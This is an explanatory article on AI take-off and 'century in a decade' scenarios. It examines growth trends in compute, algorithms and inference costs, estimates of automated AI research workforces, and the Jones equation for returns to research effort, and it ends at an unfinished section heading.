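# AI take-off scenarios: capability rising by orders of magnitude within a decade

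## What it means for AI capability to rise by orders of magnitude

AI take-off is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect a take-off usually argue that AI research is intellectual work, and that if AI systems can do it, better AI can help produce still better AI, which speeds up progress. Researchers disagree about whether a take-off would happen, and those who expect one disagree about its speed, that is, whether it would take weeks or decades.

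Some researchers think AI capability could rise tenfold, a hundredfold or far more within ten years (each factor of ten is one order of magnitude). They think this could lead to a "century in a decade", meaning ten years with as much technological progress as a hundred years at the recent pace. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, make this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They judge a century in a decade more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow down.

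In this debate, "tenfold" can describe an increase in capability on some measure, in the amount of research that AI does, or in the pace of technological change. Evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the others.

### What rises tenfold

People who say that AI has become ten times more capable are usually referring to a specific measurement, often the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The tasks are mostly software tasks, so a model with ten times the horizon can do longer jobs of that kind, but how much better it is at other work remains an open question.

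AI research effort is the total research work done by all running AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure it as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. It can rise tenfold without any model becoming cleverer, because a company can run ten times as many copies. Human parity is the point at which AI research effort equals that of all human researchers, who number about ten million by their estimate.

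Running more copies of an AI system does not always make up for each copy being less capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that AI can do from its research output per unit of computing on those tasks. Standard growth models merge the two into a single stock of research labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord raises a related objection to models in which AI labour only becomes cheaper to run. He writes that they describe a "labour explosion" and do not model the intelligence explosion itself. He grants that they may still give a lower bound,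 since developers could put some of the effort into making the systems smarter.

In a "century in a decade" scenario, the tenfold increase is in the speed of progress. Ord gives the simplest case: if AI made AI research run ten times as fast without otherwise changing its course, each calendar year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. Ord thinks even that could be dangerously fast.

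Growth in one of these quantities does not imply equal growth in another, though arguments often assume it does. A tenfold improvement in AI over a year would produce ten times as much research only if research output rose in proportion to the length of the software tasks AI can complete. Ten times as much research would make technology advance ten times as fast only if each extra unit of research produced as much progress as the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not make this second assumption. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise 600-fold over the ten years, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Their case depends on the expectation that effort will grow by far more than that.

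### Compounding over ten years

Ten years is long enough for ordinary-looking annual rates to produce very large totals.

| Total rise over ten years | Rise each year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 26% | 3 years |
| Hundredfold | 58% | 18 months |
| Thousandfold | 100% (a doubling) | 12 months |
| Ten-million-fold | fivefold | about 5 months |
| Hundred-billion-fold | between twelve- and thirteenfold | a little over 3 months |

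Growing tenfold in a decade takes only 26% growth a year, a rate that many young industries have kept up for a while. The ten-million-fold row is the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* for growth in AI research effort in the decade after human parity. The number of human researchers grows about 4% a year, or less than 50% over a decade.

Ten-year totals are very sensitive to the annual growth rate. After ten years, quintupling every year gives a total about 10,000 times larger than doubling every year. If a forecaster assumes fivefold annual growth and the true rate is fourfold, the ten-year total will be about nine times too high. Any ten-year total in this field is therefore much less certain than the annual rate behind it, and the annual rates are themselves rough.

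An average growth rate also doesn't show when the growth happens. If the total grows fivefold every year, it rises about 3,000-fold in five years, and four fifths of the final level is added in the last year. Many take-off theories predict super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising, such as 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Most of a decade's increase could then fall within a year or two.

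### Ten times on which scale?

The same progress in chess can correctly be described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. If a chess program gains 100 points every year for ten years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise about 316-fold, or 78% a year. Ord uses chess to make this point against papers that report only linear progress in the game.

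A phrase like "ten times" also makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, because 0°C is just the point where water freezes. Most AI test scores lack a true zero too. If one system scores 60% and another 40%, the first is probably better, but it doesn't follow that it is one and a half times as good. Adding easy questions to the test would change the ratio without changing either system.

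Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what goes into AI. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method halves the computing that a given result needs, effective compute doubles on the same chips. This quantity has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with between 100,000 and a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, a model about four years older, and that later refinements bring the factor closer to ten million. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer hard questions about science and law. These estimates compare the models' inputs, and nobody can say whether GPT-4 is a million times more capable than GPT-2 or ten times.

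Some measures can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system's failure rate falls from one task in ten to one in a hundred and then one in a thousand, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, while the average run between failures grows from ten tasks to a thousand. If it stops failing altogether, its success rate is 100% and the run between failures is infinite. As Ord points out, the time horizon behaves somewhat like that average run. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but the system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at anything that calls for originality.

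If a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm, so a claim that capability will grow this way holds on either scale. A claim that progress is accelerating may depend on the scale, because a quantity can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm does not. The evidence for acceleration is also mixed across metrics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have put the most effort into training. Another test, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable acceleration, but it had little chance of revealing any because it had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models.

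### From Good's argument to a measurable speed

The idea of take-off is about as old as AI. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. In the best-known version, from 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would then certainly follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine within the twentieth century. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a later paper on the economics of the intelligence explosion that many people have since questioned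 the argument.

The argument doesn't specify a rate of improvement. The second machine might be only a little better than the first, and the third better by even less, in which case the explosion would die out. Current work therefore studies the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms, data and methods used to build AI, and the better AI then improves them further, on the same hardware. The loop's course depends on the returns to research effort, r, and the generation time. The value of r determines whether fully automated research speeds up (above 1), holds its pace (1) or slows down (below 1). The generation time is how long one cycle of the loop takes. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

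The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies take-off by roughly how long AI takes to go from human-level to superintelligent. Take-off is slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Later writers used the same labels for very different lengths of time, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining take-off speed by world economic output instead. He called take-off slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" take-off would be the fastest economic growth in history. It would also rule out a world that looks normal until shortly before it is transformed. The forecasting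 project AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, around the beginnings of farming and early civilisation. The Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard, because each doubling between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that Christiano's test can give a misleading result because AI starts as a small part of the economy. In an invented example, AI accounts for 1 unit of a world output of 100 and grows 25-fold every year, while everything else grows 3%. Output is 127 after one year and 730 after two. It more than quintuples in the second year, after growing only about 40% over the previous four. This take-off counts as fast under the test, although the AI sector grew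 at the same rate throughout.

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a measure closer to the technology in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. It is the time between when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. It also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of all the workers concerned.

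On this definition, the length of take-off depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% system, and on how fast effective compute grows in between. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess is that the 100% system takes 10,000 times as much. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little under six years at the fivefold rate and two years at the hundredfold rate. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, his overall probabilities were about 10% for a take-off of under three months, 25% for under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. These probabilities predate GPT-4, and he called them "very much in flux".

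These figures depend heavily on the starting point. Davidson's probability of a take-off under three years falls from 50% to 30% if the take-off is measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so this period starts earlier, when AI is adding less to its own progress. Both of the periods he measures end roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson separately guessed that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless people choose to go slower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model that starts from another milestone, an "Automated Coder" that automates machine-learning engineering. Its duration of 18 months at full speed, taken from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, therefore covers a different period from Davidson's three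 years.

### Speed, starting date and effects

How fast take-off goes is a separate question from when it begins. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2060 and think the last stretch will take a month, or expect it within a few years and think the last stretch will take ten years. Speed and timing are still linked, but a faster take-off can go with either a later or an earlier arrival. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that if the computing needed to train human-level AI is fixed, a faster take-off means a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research. If human-level AI instead turns out to need much less computing than expected, it arrives sooner and take-off is also faster. When Davidson lowered his median estimate of the computing required from 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, his probability of a take-off under one year rose from 25% to 40%.

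Capability is also distinct from its effects on the world. Davidson calls the first "capabilities takeoff" and the second "impact takeoff", and he expected impact to take longer. His central guess was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He expected actual use to take roughly ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that developers manage to align AI (make it pursue the goals they intend). New technologies normally take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and firms facing replacement would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions even to an AI they had good reason to trust. Physical limits also matter. In his growth model, if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay fixed, even an infinite supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold.

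The gap affects what outsiders can observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes fast progress inside laboratories combined with slow adoption outside them. The public would then see little until companies released their systems, and economic output figures would reflect the progress late. Davidson put the probability at about 15% that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, around 3% of output, before some AI system was capable of disempowering humanity. Modest improvements can also spread quickly and change the economy without a dramatic jump in capability.

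## Growth in computing, algorithms and the number of AI workers

The argument that AI research effort will rise by orders of magnitude starts from measured trends in quantities such as the computing power developers use and the cost of running a trained model. In March 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill concluded that if five of these trends continued until human parity, AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, and in the long run it cannot grow faster than the world population, which grows about 1% a year.

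They call this 600 times faster, which is the ratio of the two annual growth rates (2,400% to 4%). But AI research effort would double only about 80 times as often, since it doubles every two and a half months at 25-fold growth a year and every 18 years at 4%.

### More computing for training, and better methods

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that it has grown about 4.5-fold a year for leading models since 2010, and this rate has held. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, reports fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more computing power each year, which together give roughly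 fivefold growth. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain because companies now publish little about their training runs.

Moorhouse and MacAskill used a figure of threefold a year for the gain from better training methods, and most later estimates are higher. Researchers often make these estimates by choosing a capability level and measuring how fast the computing needed to reach it falls across successive models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one capability scale, estimates about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by looking only at how fast developers catch up with a level that some model has already reached.

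Estimated rates of algorithmic progress often rest on a handful of models, and some of the rates are absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute, which works out to about 240-million-fold progress a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions this case and gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training methods together, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of the gain probably comes from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name.

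Developers also improve a model after its main training run, for example by teaching it to use tools or to reason at length before answering. Moorhouse and MacAskill assumed that these post-training enhancements yield a threefold gain each year, a figure they took from Anthropic, which called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. Nobody has published a reliable trend since, because companies disclose so little about the computing they use at this stage. Epoch AI lists individual techniques that improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and a one-off gain of roughly tenfold from the first reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Its guess of tenfold for all training methods is close to the ninefold that results from multiplying Moorhouse and MacAskill's two threefold rates.

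If training compute keeps growing and training methods keep improving at their March 2025 rates, effective compute grows a little over tenfold a year. Including post-training improvements raises this to about fortyfold, which the paper rounds down to "more than 30x".

### More copies, run more cheaply

Training progress can produce a smarter model, or one of the same ability that is cheaper to run. Moorhouse and MacAskill base their 25-fold estimate on the fall in running costs. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By early 2025 a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. Moorhouse and MacAskill took this as a decline of around tenfold a year.

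Later evidence suggests that tenfold is too high for this purpose. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but attributes only about threefold to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers. Only the threefold part belongs in the calculation. The number of copies that can run at once is the available computing divided by the computing each copy needs. Cheaper chips don't reduce the computing each copy needs, and their effect is already counted as growth in available computing, so the tenfold figure counts some hardware progress twice. Tadepalli pools the threefold estimate with three others based on training and gets about 2.5-fold a year.

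Studies of the whole market find even slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price of running AI fell 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, so a dollar bought about 3.4 times as much each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates a fall of about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%) from January 2025 to July 2026, so a dollar bought about 1.7 times as much each year. In both studies, the fall comes from new models that do more for a similar price, while the prices of existing models hardly change.

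At the other extreme, Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Such studies track the cheapest model that passes a threshold, whereas the market indexes cover every model on sale. The cheapest capable model is the right basis for estimating how many AI researchers could be run. But a small model can probably match an old test score more easily than it can match research ability, so a threefold fall each year seems a fairer central estimate than a tenfold one.

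Theory supports the same conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the tenfold rate by arguing that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. They cite a study of a simple board game in which training and running compute traded off almost one for one. For language models, however, their footnote implies a smaller saving. Training compute is proportional to a model's size times the amount of training data, and the best results come from growing both together. A model half the size, trained on half the data, costs half as much to run but uses a quarter of the training compute. Halving the running cost at the same ability therefore takes a fourfold gain in effective training compute, so tenfold annual growth in effective compute cuts running costs by the square root of ten, or 3.2-fold, each year.

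The fifth rate is growth in the hardware available to run models, which they put at 2.5-fold a year. Growth has kept up that pace and was somewhat faster in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled that year. OpenAI's stock grew about fourfold, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put growth in spending on computing at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

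| Input | Yearly growth assumed in March 2025 | Later figures | Has the rate held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 5× | Yes |
| Training methods | 3× | about 6×; 10× including post-training | Yes, and it may be too low |
| Post-training | 3× | no separate trend | Unknown |
| Cheaper running | 10× | about 3× without hardware gains | Probably too high |
| Hardware to run models | 2.5× | 3× in 2025 | Yes |

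The 25-fold estimate is the product of the last two rows. It leaves out post-training, which Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate would raise it to 75-fold. If running costs fell threefold a year instead of tenfold, the product would be between 7.5-fold and 9-fold a year. AI research effort would then double about every four months, still about 50 times as often as human research effort.

### Ten-year totals and where growth stops

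Growth of 25-fold a year would compound to about 10^14-fold in a decade. Moorhouse and MacAskill project less than that without a software feedback loop, because they expect electricity supply and other constraints to stop the growth of training compute after another 10,000-fold increase, probably well within ten years. They assume that training methods improve about 5.4-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute, or roughly 1,000-fold in all. They also project 10,000-fold growth in the hardware for running models.

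| | No feedback loop | With feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| Training methods | 10^3 | 10^9 |
| Hardware to run models | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| AI research effort, as they calculate it | 10^11 | 10^17 |
| AI research effort, with the square-root rule for running costs | about 3 × 10^7 | about 3 × 10^10 |

The last row applies the exchange rate from the paper's footnote but does not appear in the paper itself. Using that rate lowers the yearly average without a feedback loop from more than twelvefold to between five- and sixfold.

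The second column adds a million-fold gain from AI improving its own software. They argue there is room for this gain because a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24 operations by adulthood. If a model trained with 10^29 operations were only as capable as a human, it would be learning 100,000 times less efficiently, and they doubt that the brain is anywhere near the best possible learner.

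*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives total growth in this scenario as 10^17-fold in a table and 10^16-fold in the text. The table's figure matches its components. Effective training compute rises ten-million-fold and then a million-fold, which makes 10^13, and growth in the hardware for running AI multiplies that by 10^4. The text gives the combined rise in training compute as a trillion (10^12), so its total is ten times too low. The current web version still contains both totals. It also gives growth in the slowest scenario for the decade after human parity as ten-million-fold in a table and ten-billion-fold in the text.

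Training compute has already risen part of the way to the ceiling in the web version, which is about 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. That leaves room for a 400-fold increase, which would take a little under four years from Grok 4's release in July 2025 if compute grew fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that training compute would grow another 3,000-fold by 2030 if the trend continued, which would exceed this ceiling.

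The 10,000-fold rise in running hardware assumes that growth of 2.5-fold a year continues for ten years, which is doubtful because of the spending it would require. If chips keep giving about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending must rise about 1.7-fold a year, or roughly 180-fold in a decade. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. A 180-fold rise from there would take annual spending above today's world output. Chips could improve faster, or AI could make the economy much larger, but the second possibility assumes much of what the argument is meant to show.

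Leading companies can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, which brings them to about 80% within five years. After that, maintaining fourfold growth would require investment to more than double each year.

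### How many AI researchers one company could run

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use existing hardware to estimate how large the AI workforce would be when AI first reaches expert level. They calculate that OpenAI alone has enough computing to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts have also attempted, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

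The central estimate is twice the number of human researchers in the world, and frontier AI companies employ only thousands. It is also far above the 100,000 expert-level AI researchers that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine at the start of the process. If the estimate is roughly right, there would be enough hardware for AI research effort to match human research effort, and the remaining obstacle would be the lack of a model good enough to use it.

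The estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its running capacity for research and serve no customers. The token figure is the least certain part. It is based on how much models write in a day-long attempt at a research task, and they may need to write far more or far less to do a good researcher's work. If a day of expert research took 50 million tokens, a hundred times the central figure, the same hardware would support 200,000 researchers.

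There is some reason to expect higher running costs. Toby Ord has argued that newer training, in which models learn by trial and error to reason for longer, helps mainly by letting them use longer outputs, so developers must spend more on every task to get the benefit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly after it is first reached, and that the data behind Ord's estimate are limited. Both could be right, in which case the first expert-level AI researchers would be expensive and few, but their number would grow quickly.

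Chan and colleagues expect efficiency gains alone to expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The expansion would take a little over four years if the automated workforce tripled each year, and two years if it grew tenfold each year.

### Whether more computing means more research

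All these projections treat research effort as proportional to effective compute, though Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that this is debatable. Chan and colleagues note that if software progress reduces the compute needed to run a model, the same hardware supports proportionally more copies. If the progress instead produces a more capable model, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers the improvement is worth, and Chan and colleagues call the usual assumption of proportionality "potentially questionable".

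One reason for doubt is that performance tends to rise with the logarithm of computing. The leading score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly since late 2024, by 14 points a year, while the inputs have grown exponentially. On this view, each tenfold increase in inputs raises capability by about the same amount, and a 10^11-fold increase would raise it by eleven times that amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill now acknowledge signs that returns to scaling up the main training run are shrinking faster than before. More of the improvement comes from training models to reason, and those gains must eventually slow as well.

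How much each step on the index is worth is a separate question, as it is with chess ratings. Epoch AI treats the index and the logarithm of the time horizon as alternative measures of capability, so a steady rise in the index can accompany exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can do. The 25-fold estimate partly avoids this question, because Moorhouse and MacAskill hold ability fixed and put all the progress into more copies. The logarithm matters most for whether and when AI becomes good enough at research, which their projection for the decade after parity takes as given.

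Some doubt that many weak researchers can replace a strong one, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this supports their case. Developers will make models smarter whenever that is worth more than running extra copies, they say, so counting copies gives a lower bound. They note that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, and that in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player, beat a team of four strong advisers and tens of thousands of voters. But if AI stays below the best human researchers, adding copies may not make up the difference, just as a larger crowd of weaker players would not obviously have beaten Kasparov.

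Tadepalli models AI research as many tasks that all need doing. AI can perform only some of them, and humans must do the rest, which limits total output however many AI copies run. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, output can be at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the human researchers would produce alone, where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With his central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 6 times human output when AI can do half the tasks, about 370 times at 90%, and more than 100,000 times at 99%.

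The effect of a 1,000-fold increase in copies thus depends almost entirely on which tasks AI still cannot do. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe parity as the point where AI can do almost all the cognitive work of research. If that is accurate, the limit set by the remaining tasks is too high to matter for some time. However, they measure parity by total contribution, so AI could reach it by doing a huge amount of work on perhaps half the tasks. In that case, the growth they expect after parity would stall quickly.

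Another objection is that multiplying the rates together assumes each could continue without the others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the LSTM to reach the same performance in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, the advantage of modern methods exceeds 20,000-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) at the size of 2023's leading models, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from two ideas whose value grew as training runs got larger. That source of progress would stop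 if training compute stopped growing.

This evidence also has weaknesses. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the headline figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training, which may depend less on scale. Epoch AI points out that models kept getting better over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and better data seems the likelier explanation. Earlier, developers trained a small language model called DistilBERT on the outputs of a larger one, and it kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. That method requires an already trained larger model, so it is better for spreading existing capabilities than for reaching new ones.

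The objection weakens the 10^11 projection less than it first appears to, because Moorhouse and MacAskill tie progress in methods to growth in training compute in that projection. It applies more strongly to their conservative scenario for the decade after parity, in which methods improve 10,000-fold with no growth in training compute.

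## The feedback loop when AI does AI research

Moorhouse and MacAskill's higher projection includes a million-fold gain from AI improving its own software. A gain that large requires the feedback loop to stay strong as the easy improvements run out. Economists have a standard equation for how research progress depends on a growing workforce and on ideas getting harder to find. Applied to AI, it gives a clear condition for acceleration, but the data for checking that condition are poor.

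### One turn of the loop

If a company's AI systems did all of its AI research, they would think of changes to the training method, write the code, test each change on small models and keep the ones that helped. After enough improvements, the company would train a new model to take over the research. The new model might need less computing to do the same work, so that more copies could run, or it might be a better researcher. Either way, the company would get more research out of the same hardware, and the next round of improvements should come faster.

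Chan and colleagues note that older technologies have loops of this kind too. For example, engineers design faster chips using software that runs on fast chips. AI may differ in how much of the work the technology itself would do. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work behind the next one. To show why the size of the workforce matters, they argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth of their present researchers.

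Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a leading model. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker. The essay also describes two slower loops that involve hardware. AI could design better chips, which take many months to reach production, and robots could build more chip factories, which takes years. Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it.

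The basic equation leaves out limits on computing and training data, tasks that AI can't do, and the length of training runs, all of which could slow the loop.

### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how research turns into technology, and several recent models of the software loop start from its central equation. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

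Here A is software quality, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and E is research effort. In practice, software quality usually means efficiency, so if this year's methods reach a given result with a third of the computing last year's needed, A has tripled. This leaves open how to count improvements that make a model more capable instead of more efficient.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the gain from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the speed, because they duplicate one another's work and are hard to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

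The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, an effect economists call fishing out. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1, every doubling of quality halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

With a fixed team, growth therefore keeps slowing down. Jones explained steady technological growth by a growing population, which supplies more and more researchers. In the software loop the researchers are AI systems, and better software supplies them. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

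dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c stands for k^λ. The growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, express the same condition as a single number with a threshold at 1.

Researchers can try to measure r because it also applies outside the loop, when humans do the research. Suppose the number of human researchers and the quality of software both grow by a steady percentage each year. The growth rate of quality, E^λ / A^β, can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast. This means λ times the growth rate of researchers must equal β times the growth rate of quality, so quality grows r times as fast as the number of researchers. If r is 2, each doubling of researchers eventually brings two doublings of quality, a fourfold improvement. Inside the loop, that improvement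 would in turn supply four times as many AI researchers.

The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality take if β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 months | 6.4 | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the top row, quality grows roughly as the square of time. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote) at a particular date. Nobody expects software quality to become infinite, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below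 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

AI could greatly speed up its own development even with r below 1. When AI first takes over the research, the workforce may jump from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions, and progress would jump with it. Forethought separates this initial speed-up from what happens next, when the speed-up fades if r is below 1 and builds on itself if r is above 1.

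### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from research by humans. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three subfields of AI. It uses the number of papers published each year as a proxy for research effort, and takes efficiency growth from existing estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given result had fallen.

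Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Only the language-model interval lies wholly above 1. The reinforcement-learning interval is too wide to be very informative. At its low end, doubling the number of researchers would improve software by 30%, and at its high end, more than sixfold.

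These intervals also leave out much of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each subfield, but a good estimate would need a series of measurements over time. With so little data, they had to use a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior guess and updates it. They chose fairly vague priors under which exponential growth was the typical outcome. The intervals take these priors, the paper counts and Jones's equation as given, and all three could be wrong.

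Ho and Whitfill's second approach uses data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares of research spending, these figures give growth in total research input of about 3.2-fold a year. They put the growth in software efficiency at threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of input growth gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

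This result depends heavily on the figure for software progress, which is disputed. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, the same calculation would give about 1.6.

Forethought also reports an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency. Forethought gives the software loop roughly a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress on its own. That seems fair, since the central estimates cluster slightly above 1 and the uncertainty extends far to either side.

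### Biases in the estimates

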